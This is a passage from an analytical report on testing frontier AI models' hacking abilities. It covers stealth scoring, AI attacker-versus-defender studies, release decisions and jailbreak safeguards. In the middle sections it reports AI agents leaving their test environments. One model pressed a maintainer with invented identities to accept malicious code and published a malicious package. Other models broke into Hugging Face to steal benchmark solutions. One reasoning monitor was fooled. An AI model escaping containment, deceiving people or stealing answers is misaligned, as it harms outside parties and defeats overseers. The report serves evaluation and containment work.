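The models that took over Zero Energy didn't have to hide because, as Thesis9 points out, no security team was watching the network. In a real company, an attacker can get every technical step right and still fail if someone notices the intrusion in time. Most hacking tests don't measure whether a model can avoid detection. They end when the model produces the flag, so a model that sets off hundreds of alarms scores the same as one that sets off none.

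Operational security is an attacker's skill at keeping defenders from noticing, tracing or shutting out an intrusion. Evasion, which Irregular scores separately, covers only hiding from security and monitoring tools.

AISI's first ranges tested neither stealth nor operational security, and AISI acknowledged that they did not penalize models for setting off alarms. This makes success easier and gives a model no reason to be careful. When the token budget is also limited, the best strategy is often the fastest and loudest one, so a noisy run doesn't prove that the model couldn't have been quiet.

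Even after a model had completed both ranges, the institute said its evidence didn't show how models would perform "against defended enterprise systems", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### Irregular's evasion scores

The clearest numbers on stealth come from the evasion domain of Irregular's atomic challenges. The same models averaged between 85% and 100% in the other two domains, but in evasion they stayed near 50%:

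| Results | Model | Average success rate in evasion |
|---|---|---|
| First report | GPT-5.5 | 54% |
| First report | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% |
| Second report | GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% |
| Second report | GPT-6 Astra | 52% |

Astra solved two and a half times as many real-system challenges as Sol, but Irregular found Astra's evasion score "essentially unchanged". This has at least three possible explanations.

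The models may really be worse at hiding than at breaking in. Competition puzzles give credit only for finding the flag, so a model that learned from them would have had little practice avoiding detection. If so, the models can evade detection but not reliably, since Irregular reports that GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved every challenge at least once, including those on evasion.

The tasks may also distinguish poorly between models. A success rate near 50% is normally ideal for comparing models, but only if better models succeed more often. Success might instead depend mostly on luck, such as when a monitoring tool happens to check a machine. Exam designers describe how strongly success depends on ability with a discrimination constant, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty in the logistic model. If the constant is 1, a two-unit gain in ability raises a model's success rate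 from 50% to 88%, but if it is 0.1, the same gain raises the rate to only 55%.

The suite is also small, and Irregular doesn't publish the number of attempts. If it made 70 attempts per model at the evasion challenges, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 8 points, and a real improvement of 10 points could easily go undetected.

Finally, the models may not have known how much noise mattered. Irregular keeps its prompts private, so outsiders can't tell whether it warned the models that an alert meant failure. Such a warning can also lead a model to refuse. When Booz Allen told models to be stealthy, OpenAI's general model refused the task, while a version tuned for cyber work accepted it. Refusals are a less likely cause of Sol's low score, because Irregular tested it without the cyber protections used for the public version.

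Irregular could tell these explanations apart fairly easily by having human experts try the same challenges under the same conditions. If the experts nearly always succeeded, the models would have a real gap in skill, and if they also succeeded about half the time, the tasks would be suspect. Irregular could also run the models with and without an explicit warning about alarms. For now, the scores show that the models' other gains didn't carry over to these particular tasks, but they are weak evidence that models can't avoid detection.

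### Irregular's statements on operational security

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Irregular wrote that it still saw obstacles to using the model's abilities in the real world because of "limitations in areas such as operational security". It made the same point about Sol, which it said had "clear limitations" in operational security and orchestration.

The report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't repeat the statement. Its overall assessment mentions only the limit on fully hardened targets.

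This could mean that Irregular thought Astra had improved. Astra did much better than Sol on the long scenarios, which would be a good reason to drop the remark about orchestration, but its published evasion score didn't improve. Irregular has never published a definition of operational security or a score for it, so readers can't check the earlier statements either.

### Monitoring without a response

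Two other tests had monitoring in place but didn't measure stealth. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same detection systems as the original. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One found a five-step route for less than £150 in tokens.

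A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced monitor detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. A stealth score is therefore meaningless unless the evaluator names the monitoring system. AISI doesn't report how soon the alerts came or whether they would have given its staff time to stop the attack.

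Booz Allen, which sells cyber services, tested 18 models on what it calls a "live, defended" network. It checked their progress against network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than relying on the models' own claims. But its score counts only how many stages of the attack a model completed, so a model that triggered every sensor would lose no points. The same records could probably show when each model first set off an alarm.

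Liu and colleagues found that some models in the Fudan ranges could get past security software on individual machines. This is a narrower skill than going unnoticed by people watching the whole network.

### Attackers against AI defenders

In two studies from 2026, an AI defender worked on the network during the attack. Both come mainly from Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, with co-authors from CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two main simulated networks.

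The first study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026), compared attacks with and without a defender. In these comparisons, the attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either another copy of it or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics. Defenders had passwords for every machine, a full description of the network and 30 minutes to prepare.

One network simulated a technology company, and the other, a military exercise, simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The researchers counted the machines on which the attacker gained full control:

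| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | About 48 h over several sessions | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

On the military network, the Opus defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. On the enterprise network, it changed the company's passwords but did not change the monitoring system's default passwords. The attacker got into that system, found the new company passwords in its logs and took over the company's accounts.

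These results are uncertain because the researchers ran each defended condition only once. The attacker's results also varied a lot without a defender. In another undefended session on the enterprise network, the attacker took over only six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. It took over the same number against the Opus defender.

The military comparison is also uneven because the attacker had about 48 hours without a defender but less than seven with one. In its first undefended session of just over four hours, it took three machines, so over a similar period the defender's effect may have been closer to a drop from three machines to none than from 16 to none.

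Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested defenders in one-hour sessions on MHBench, an open-source set of simulated networks. On a network of 30 machines with no defender, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags. With a defender on one machine, it captured between 18 and 21. With a defender on every machine, or one central defender controlling them all, it captured none. In both of these cases, the defenders made every server unreachable, which would stop an intruder but could also stop customers and staff from using the network.

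The paper's main claim is that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. That range fits the results for the stronger defences, but not those for the single-machine defences on the larger MHBench network. It also doesn't fit the result for alias2-mini on the enterprise network, where the attacker took as many machines as it had without a defender.

### Twenty attacks in the style of known groups

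The second study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), used the same two networks and the same defender models. The attacker was again Opus 4.6, this time instructed to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. Each imitated group attacked each network once against each defender, for 20 runs in total. The attacker had about five and a half hours, and the defender again had a 30-minute head start.

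| Network | Defender | Runs counted as compromised | Average machines taken | Runs in which the defender noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 5 of 5 | 9.8 | 3 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 5 | 0.4 | 1, with no figure for 3 |

All ten enterprise runs counted as compromises, while the military network runs counted as nine successful defences and one draw. But the scoring was a little inconsistent. The study's definition of a compromise required control of the company's central accounts or at least three machines, yet one enterprise run counted as a compromise although the attacker took only two machines and got no further than the firewalls. A military run in which the attacker also took two machines counted as a successful defence because the break-in came after the defender's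 session had ended.

Detection often didn't stop the attacker. Defenders detected seven of the ten enterprise attacks, but all seven still counted as compromises. The fastest detection took eight minutes, and that attacker went on to take over all 12 machines. In another run, the attacker took over the whole network undetected in 84 minutes.

Balassone and colleagues concluded that network design and preparation mattered more than detection, so their experiments are better evidence about hardening than about stealth. Barriers between parts of the military network kept attackers at its edge even when the defender never detected them. On the enterprise network, changing default passwords before the attack limited the damage more than responding during it.

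Most attackers gave themselves away by scanning the network and repeatedly guessing passwords. None used the usual methods of hiding, although three of the groups they were imitating are known for them. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, attackers became harder to detect, but only as a side effect of a tool they had taken over.

This suggests that Opus 4.6 doesn't hide well by default, even when it is playing a stealthy group. It doesn't show that the model is unable to hide, since the researchers left prompts focused on stealth for future work. They also used only one attacking model, which is considerably weaker than GPT-6 Astra.

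Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in these results. In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, the company uses the first study to promote alias2-mini to governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It highlights how quickly the model secured the MHBench networks but doesn't mention that the model lost 11 of 13 machines on the enterprise network. The second study declares no competing interests. Both studies do report alias2-mini's failures, so their detailed results are more trustworthy than the headline claims.

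### What a sound test would record

A test of stealth should record when the model reaches its goal, when the first alert appears and when the defenders shut the model out. It can then report the share of runs in which the model reaches its goal before containment. If *g* is the time to the goal, *a* the time to the first alert and *r* the time defenders need to respond, the attack succeeds only when

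*g* < *a* + *r*.

Suppose a model takes over a simulated network in 12 of 12 runs with nobody watching. The evaluator then passes the recorded activity through a monitoring system to see when it would have raised an alert, and assumes that a security team would shut the model out one hour later:

| Runs | Goal reached after | First alert after | Shut out after | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 h | No alert | Never | Yes |
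| 1 | 5 h | 4.5 h | 5.5 h | Yes |
| 4 | 8 h | 3 h | 4 h | No |
| 5 | 10 h | 0.5 h | 1.5 h | No |

The number of successes falls from 12 to three, and the 95% interval for the true success rate falls from 74–100% to about 5–57%, although the model did the same things in both cases.

The result also depends heavily on how quickly the defenders respond. The model would succeed in seven of the 12 runs if they took six hours, perhaps because the attack came at night, and in all 12 if they took ten hours. An evaluator should therefore report results for several response times.

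Replaying old runs takes few resources, but it assumes the model would behave the same way if it knew someone was watching. It might work more quietly, or find another way in after defenders shut it out, so evaluators also need live tests in which they tell the model that detection can end the run.

In Balassone and colleagues' ten enterprise runs, the defenders noticed the attacker in seven, with a median time to detection of 35 minutes. This median makes the defenders look faster than they were because it leaves out the three runs without an alert. If those three count as slower than all the rest, the median for the ten runs rises to about 85 minutes.

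Evaluators should also run the same attack with and without defenders, with equal time limits and several attempts in each condition. It would help to add a third condition in which the defender secures the network beforehand but doesn't respond during the attack. Comparing it with the undefended runs would show the effect of hardening, and comparing it with the fully defended runs would show the effect of detection and response.

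Evaluators should also score the defenders, recording how many false alarms the defenders raise when no attack is under way and whether ordinary users can still do their work. Otherwise a defender could get a perfect score by disconnecting every machine.

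## Keeping the tests contained

Evaluators also have to keep the agent inside the test. Security firms have long run dangerous software in environments cut off from the internet, but some evaluators gave AI agents live access because real attackers have it. An online agent can download tools, look up recent flaws and contact people. It can also attack people and systems outside the test, as several agents did in 2026.

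### The incidents

AISI's incident began on 25 July 2026, during a test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, mainly so they could download tools. In 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run.

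In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models never did so in 44 runs. These rates don't reliably measure each model's tendencies, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Sol's out-of-bounds run involved an access token that another developer's agent had left online.

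In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website through a basic flaw.

Claude models reached real systems in the same way. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and later found a fourth, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. All four happened in tests built by one partner, and Willison (2026) notes that Irregular hosted the misconfigured environment for some of them. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into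 a security company's database.

OpenAI (2026) reported a related incident in one of its own tests. Its models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal solutions to the ExploitGym benchmark.

### Why the agents left the tests

Irregular's agents got online because of an error in the environment. AISI's error was in the prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. In an offline test, a broken task just produces a score of zero, but an agent with internet access may look for a solution elsewhere. The faulty prompt only partly explains why agents left the range, because some did so even when they had the instructions they needed.

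Unclear scope also contributed. AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it gave no rules for using the internet. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts didn't state any scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the fictional target's name. When Anthropic reran parts of the attempt with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

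Some models seem to have mistaken a real system for part of the exercise. OpenAI explains the break-in at the website this way. An internal Anthropic research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. It stopped its attack once it realised the mistake, but that may have been luck, because it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the attempt.

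A mistake of this kind doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did at Irregular. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and ran the model again from that point. Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task, but AISI said in August that it couldn't tell when the agent in its own incident had understood that its actions were real.

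Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned, but it also argues that a model should behave well when isolation fails. Evaluators need to plan for models that misbehave in that situation.

### What AISI changed

AISI took three days to notice the activity. On 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through an anonymity network, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

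After pausing its highest-risk cyber tests, AISI made three changes with the NCSC's support:

- **Internet access:** staff have to justify access for a test instead of granting it by default, and finer network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Live monitoring:** purpose-built monitoring follows each run and can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.
- **Test design:** designers assume that an agent may try to exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended route works.

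AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October and described the changes as the first phase of a longer effort.

Monitoring is likely to stay difficult. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. When Anthropic replayed its incidents to its own monitors, the ones that run live reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Evaluators therefore also need monitoring that doesn't depend on what the model writes, such as the traffic alert that exposed AISI's incident.

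Developers tightened their rules too. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, as Reuters reported, and now sets requirements for partners that test such models without cyber safeguards. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Irregular's experience supports that warning, since telling the models they were offline didn't keep them off the internet.

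### What offline tests miss

Taking a test offline removes parts of a real attack. Evaluators can simulate many of them, but each substitute leaves something out:

| Part of an attack | Offline substitute | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Getting tools | A local store of software packages | Tools the evaluator didn't include |
| Looking up recent flaws | Saved copies of websites and code | Anything published since the copy |
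| Researching and deceiving people | Simulated employees, websites and email | The reactions of real people |
| Attacking through shared software | A simulated code-sharing site | Real reviewers and the site's own defences |
| Setting up outside accounts and servers | Simulated service providers | Real identity checks and abuse teams |

Tools are the easiest to replace, and they were AISI's main reason for allowing access. Fresh information is harder to replace. GPT-5.6 Sol based an attack on a software fix that was 55 minutes old, which would have been impossible with a copy of the code from the day before. An evaluator could update the copy before every run, but then two models tested a week apart would face different tests.

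People are harder still to simulate, since an AI playing an employee may be easier or harder to fool than a human. AISI's incident accidentally produced a little evidence about real people. One maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. One failed attempt is little evidence of how often such deception would work, and no evaluator could responsibly repeat it on people who hadn't agreed to take part.

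Substitutes for internet access can also create new ways out. The package software in OpenAI's test was supposed to let models install tools without internet access, but the models escaped through it. A package store with no outside connection is safer, but it goes out of date. OpenAI has since moved its frontier training and evaluation to offline environments, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes.

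A very convincing simulated internet might also give models more reason to treat the real internet as a replica, as Anthropic's research model did, if they often encounter replicas in training and testing. Nobody has shown that better simulations have this effect, but the possibility is a reason to state the scope of a test clearly instead of expecting the model to work out what is real.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that some models need controlled access to realistic online environments. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), he says evaluators must get "as close as possible" to the threat they want to measure. His argument is fair for deception and attacks through outside services, but weaker for attacks within a company's network, because the Astra models solved Zero Energy offline.

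Internet access can also make results less valid. Agents can look up solutions, and in AISI's incident they used accounts left by earlier agents, so later runs weren't independent attempts. Offline runs are therefore better evidence of what a model can do unaided, although they may underestimate an attacker with internet access. Evaluators could measure the difference by running the same range offline and with a narrow, closely watched connection.

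### Scoring an out-of-scope route

Suppose a model makes 40 attempts at a range. It captures the flag by attacking the range in 20 of them, gets it from somewhere outside the permitted scope in six, and fails in 14. The evaluator could report three different success rates:

| Treatment of the six runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 65% (26 of 40) |
| Count them as failures | 50% (20 of 40) |
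| Leave them out | 59% (20 of 34) |

Counting the six runs as successes credits the model with attacks on the range that it never completed. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of them if the outside route had been closed. Leaving them out inflates the score if the model goes outside mainly when it is stuck. The clearest approach is to report 50% as the in-scope success rate and list the six runs separately. The evaluator can then block the outside route and repeat them.

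An unexpected route can still be within scope. The models that used the misconfigured router in Zero Energy were attacking the network AISI had given them, so their success counts. A model that finds a published solution has shown only that it can search. In the Hugging Face break-in, the models stole solutions, which is no evidence that they could solve the benchmark's problems, but the theft required a serious attack on a real company. An evaluator should give no benchmark credit for the stolen solutions and report the break-in as separate evidence of hacking ability.

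Evaluators should record out-of-scope actions even when the model never gets the flag. More capable models don't always behave better. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which go through software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Anthropic found that newer models did better on a faulty task it had built, whose only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real systems.

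When a task has no permitted solution, the model should stop and report that. On an ordinary capability measure, it would score zero for doing so, the same as for giving up on a solvable task. The model also needs a working way to stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

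## From test results to release decisions

After the tests, the developer must decide who may use the model and under what restrictions. OpenAI bases this decision on its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts models by capability level. Higher levels require stronger safeguards, and the highest, Critical, requires them even during development.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines both levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

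There are also two ways to reach Critical. The model can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits without a person's help. Or it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

Each level therefore has one clause about flaws in software and one about whole attacks, and these need different tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tied three of its own tests to a level. Capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, in which the model attacks real web applications without seeing their source code, counted towards High. VulnLMP, in which a model searches well-protected software for days, counted towards Critical. The table adds outside tests where they fit best:

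| Clause | Tests that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| High: finding and exploiting useful flaws | Capture-the-flag tasks, CVE-Bench, Irregular's atomic challenges | Whether the model can use the flaw in a real attack |
| High: whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | The Last Ones, Doing Life, CyScenarioBench | How well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is |
| Critical: zero-days in many hardened systems | VulnLMP, FrontierCyber, OpenAI's expert-led tests | How many systems count as "many" |
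| Critical: new kinds of attack from a general goal | Zero Energy | Whether the attack would survive a human response |

OpenAI doesn't wait for proof of a model's hacking ability before it assigns the model a level. It has treated models as High since February 2026, and Irregular describes that level as "a conservative deployment posture" that early warning signs can trigger.

### Decisions on four OpenAI models

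OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes findings from three outside evaluators. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 might remove bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which is almost the wording that defines the High level. AISI saw the model complete The Last Ones once in ten attempts and judged that it might be able to attack small, weakly defended networks. CAISI's experts noticed only a marginal improvement over an earlier OpenAI model.

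OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and ruled out Critical, mainly because the model hadn't produced a complete exploit in VulnLMP. It released the model to the public in April, but allowed only members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies users' identities, to use it to search for flaws on a large scale or chain exploits.

In July, OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had found Sol clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, with Sol completing The Last Ones in seven of ten runs. Irregular rated it on par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. Sol again produced no complete exploit in VulnLMP. OpenAI applied that result to two smaller models in the family because they had done worse than Sol on easier tests.

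OpenAI argued that broad access to Sol would do more good than harm because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI still tightened the safeguards, which blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and warned that the defenders' advantage might narrow.

That advantage was in doubt within a month. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical designation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work didn't meet stricter security rules, and on 1 September it designated Astra as Critical.

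The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but no research advice. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a browser build that lacked some protections. OpenAI reports that it then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours, so the missing protections didn't explain its success. Astra also took over an operating system within 12 hours. Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI still chose the higher level.

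Astra became publicly available on 3 September, with stronger filters. It refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. These tests use prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also added monitors that can stop the model if it takes unauthorised actions on its own.

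AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy four days before the model's release on 17 November, and published the results two weeks after the release. GPT-6 Astra was already at OpenAI's highest level, so even a perfect score from GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't trigger a higher one.

The evidence that outside testing changed GPT-6.2 Astra before release is clearer in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, tested with some safeguards off, that rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous biological materials. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every such request.

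### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected partners so that they could look for flaws in their own software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone later that month. The two models' results on AISI's tests were too close to rank them, so the outside scores can't explain the different decisions.

The developers' own exploitation tests explain more of the difference between the release decisions. Mythos Preview had turned several Firefox crashes into working attacks, while GPT-5.5 hadn't completed an exploit in VulnLMP. OpenAI also let everyone use GPT-5.5 and tried to block dangerous requests, whereas Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview.

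The main advantage of Anthropic's approach is that people without access to the model can't jailbreak it. However, most defenders can't use the model either, and an attacker could still steal a partner's account. OpenAI moved partway towards this approach with Astra by releasing the model widely but keeping its most advanced hacking abilities for approved users.

### What a success and a failure prove

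If a model breaks into a target and the scoring is sound, the model can do so under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the test may not have elicited it.

Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks some ability. Let *e* be the chance that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. Before the test, the chance that the model has the ability and fails is (1 − *e*)/2, and the chance that it lacks the ability and fails is 1/2. After a failure, the probability that it has the ability anyway is therefore

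(1 − *e*) / (2 − *e*).

| Chance that the test would reveal the ability | Probability that the model has it despite failing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 10% | 47% |

Failing a weak test barely changes the initial 50%. A short time limit, a poor scaffold or a small token budget makes a test weaker. GPT-5.5's scores were still rising when it reached AISI's token limits, so they would probably have been higher with a larger budget. AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and the same applies to these scores.

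The same reasoning supports OpenAI's decision on Astra. Irregular's failed attempts couldn't cancel out a working attack on a hardened browser, because the Critical level depends on what a model can do. The failures are still useful evidence of how often the model would succeed.

Developers should also consider how far a model got in the tests it failed, because a result of "not solved" doesn't show how close it came. Sol never completed AISI's Doing Life range, but it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

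One model's failure is also weak evidence about what the next model can do. In VulnLMP, GPT-5.5 could only crash a program with one memory flaw, but Sol turned the same flaw into a controlled way to attack the program.

### When the evidence of safety runs out

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it fails a demanding test. If the model passes, the developer loses that reason for believing it is safe, even though the pass may not prove that the model is dangerous.

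OpenAI's evidence against the Critical level disappeared in this way during 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range, up from about half for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass a scenario 56% of the time under that rule.

With the range nearly saturated, OpenAI relied on its VulnLMP test, in which the model failed to exploit new flaws. OpenAI didn't include the range in its own tests of GPT-5.6, so the evidence on whole attacks came from AISI and Irregular. VulnLMP was the only OpenAI test still tied to the Critical threshold. By September, OpenAI had retired VulnLMP too, in favour of other benchmarks and the expert-led tests in which Astra succeeded.

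Saturation was less of a problem for the tests for the High level, which were only meant to show whether a model had reached it. OpenAI had replaced its old capture-the-flag set with 63 harder challenges, and Sol solved 96.7% of them.

OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra lacked dangerous hacking ability. The case for releasing it had to rest on its safeguards, so tests of those safeguards now matter as much as tests of hacking.

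### How independent the evaluators are

Developers largely choose who tests an unreleased model. OpenAI promised in August to work with government agencies on testing Astra, but when the system card came out, Irregular was the only outside evaluator in its section on hacking ability. AISI published its hacking results for Astra three months later. Irregular doesn't say who paid for its work on the model. A firm that depends on developers for access, and perhaps for income, has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

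Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before it delivered preliminary findings, and 18 days before it delivered its final report. For GPT-5.5, AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards. A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

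Outsiders often can't check the findings. OpenAI's summary of CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 includes no test names or scores. AISI and Irregular publish more numbers, but most of their tasks are private. Many findings also first appear in the developer's own system card. Developers grant access voluntarily, so an evaluator that published against a developer's wishes could lose access to the next model.

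These concerns have reasonable answers. Private tasks prevent contamination, and government institutes don't depend on developers for business. The system cards also include findings that embarrass OpenAI, such as AISI's success in breaking the company's safeguards.

Comparing evaluators also helps, because two evaluators can reach different verdicts on the same model and relying on either one could mislead. Irregular found little improvement in Sol over GPT-5.5, while in AISI's tests Sol completed The Last Ones seven times and GPT-5.5 twice. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time.

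These replies address concerns about bias better than concerns about mistakes. A government institute can misconfigure a private test as easily as a company can, as AISI did with Zero Energy's router. AISI disclosed that error, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding it. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing private tasks once they saturate, when secrecy matters less. They would have to hold back any that reveal unpatched flaws or closely resemble tasks still in use.

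Outside testing is usually meant to catch developers that understate their models' dangers. OpenAI's own tests of Astra gave a more alarming result than the outside tests did. OpenAI is therefore less likely to have understated the risk, though a company can also benefit from making its product look powerful.

### From capability to risk in use

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. The risk from a released model depends on its hacking ability, how easily an attacker can get past its safeguards, and what the attacker can do with its output.

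Long attacks give safeguards many chances to stop them. OpenAI expects serious misuse to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each of 100 exchanges, and each worked 95% of the time, the whole attack would get past the safeguards only 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, removes this protection.

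OpenAI tested one such jailbreak on Sol using CyberGym, the public benchmark of past software flaws. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks before OpenAI's fixes and none after them.

That result covers only one jailbreak. AISI found universal jailbreaks for Sol in every round of testing up to its release, often within hours. AISI had access to the exact policy wording and the safety monitor's reasoning, which real attackers wouldn't have. Even so, it expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks after OpenAI fixed the reported ones. The safeguards therefore make an attack slower and riskier, but a high capability score is still a reason for concern.

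The gap between capability and risk is smaller for open-weight models. AISI points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards and run it where no one can monitor it. NIST reports that Kimi K3 attempted attacks even with its safeguards on. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights.

An attacker still needs computing power, a target and some idea of what to do with the access. But testing a model with safeguards off is now nearly the same as testing the released product. When OpenAI or Anthropic restricts a closed model, it delays wide access to the model's hacking ability until an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken months. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes AISI's warning that defenders "have a short window to prepare".
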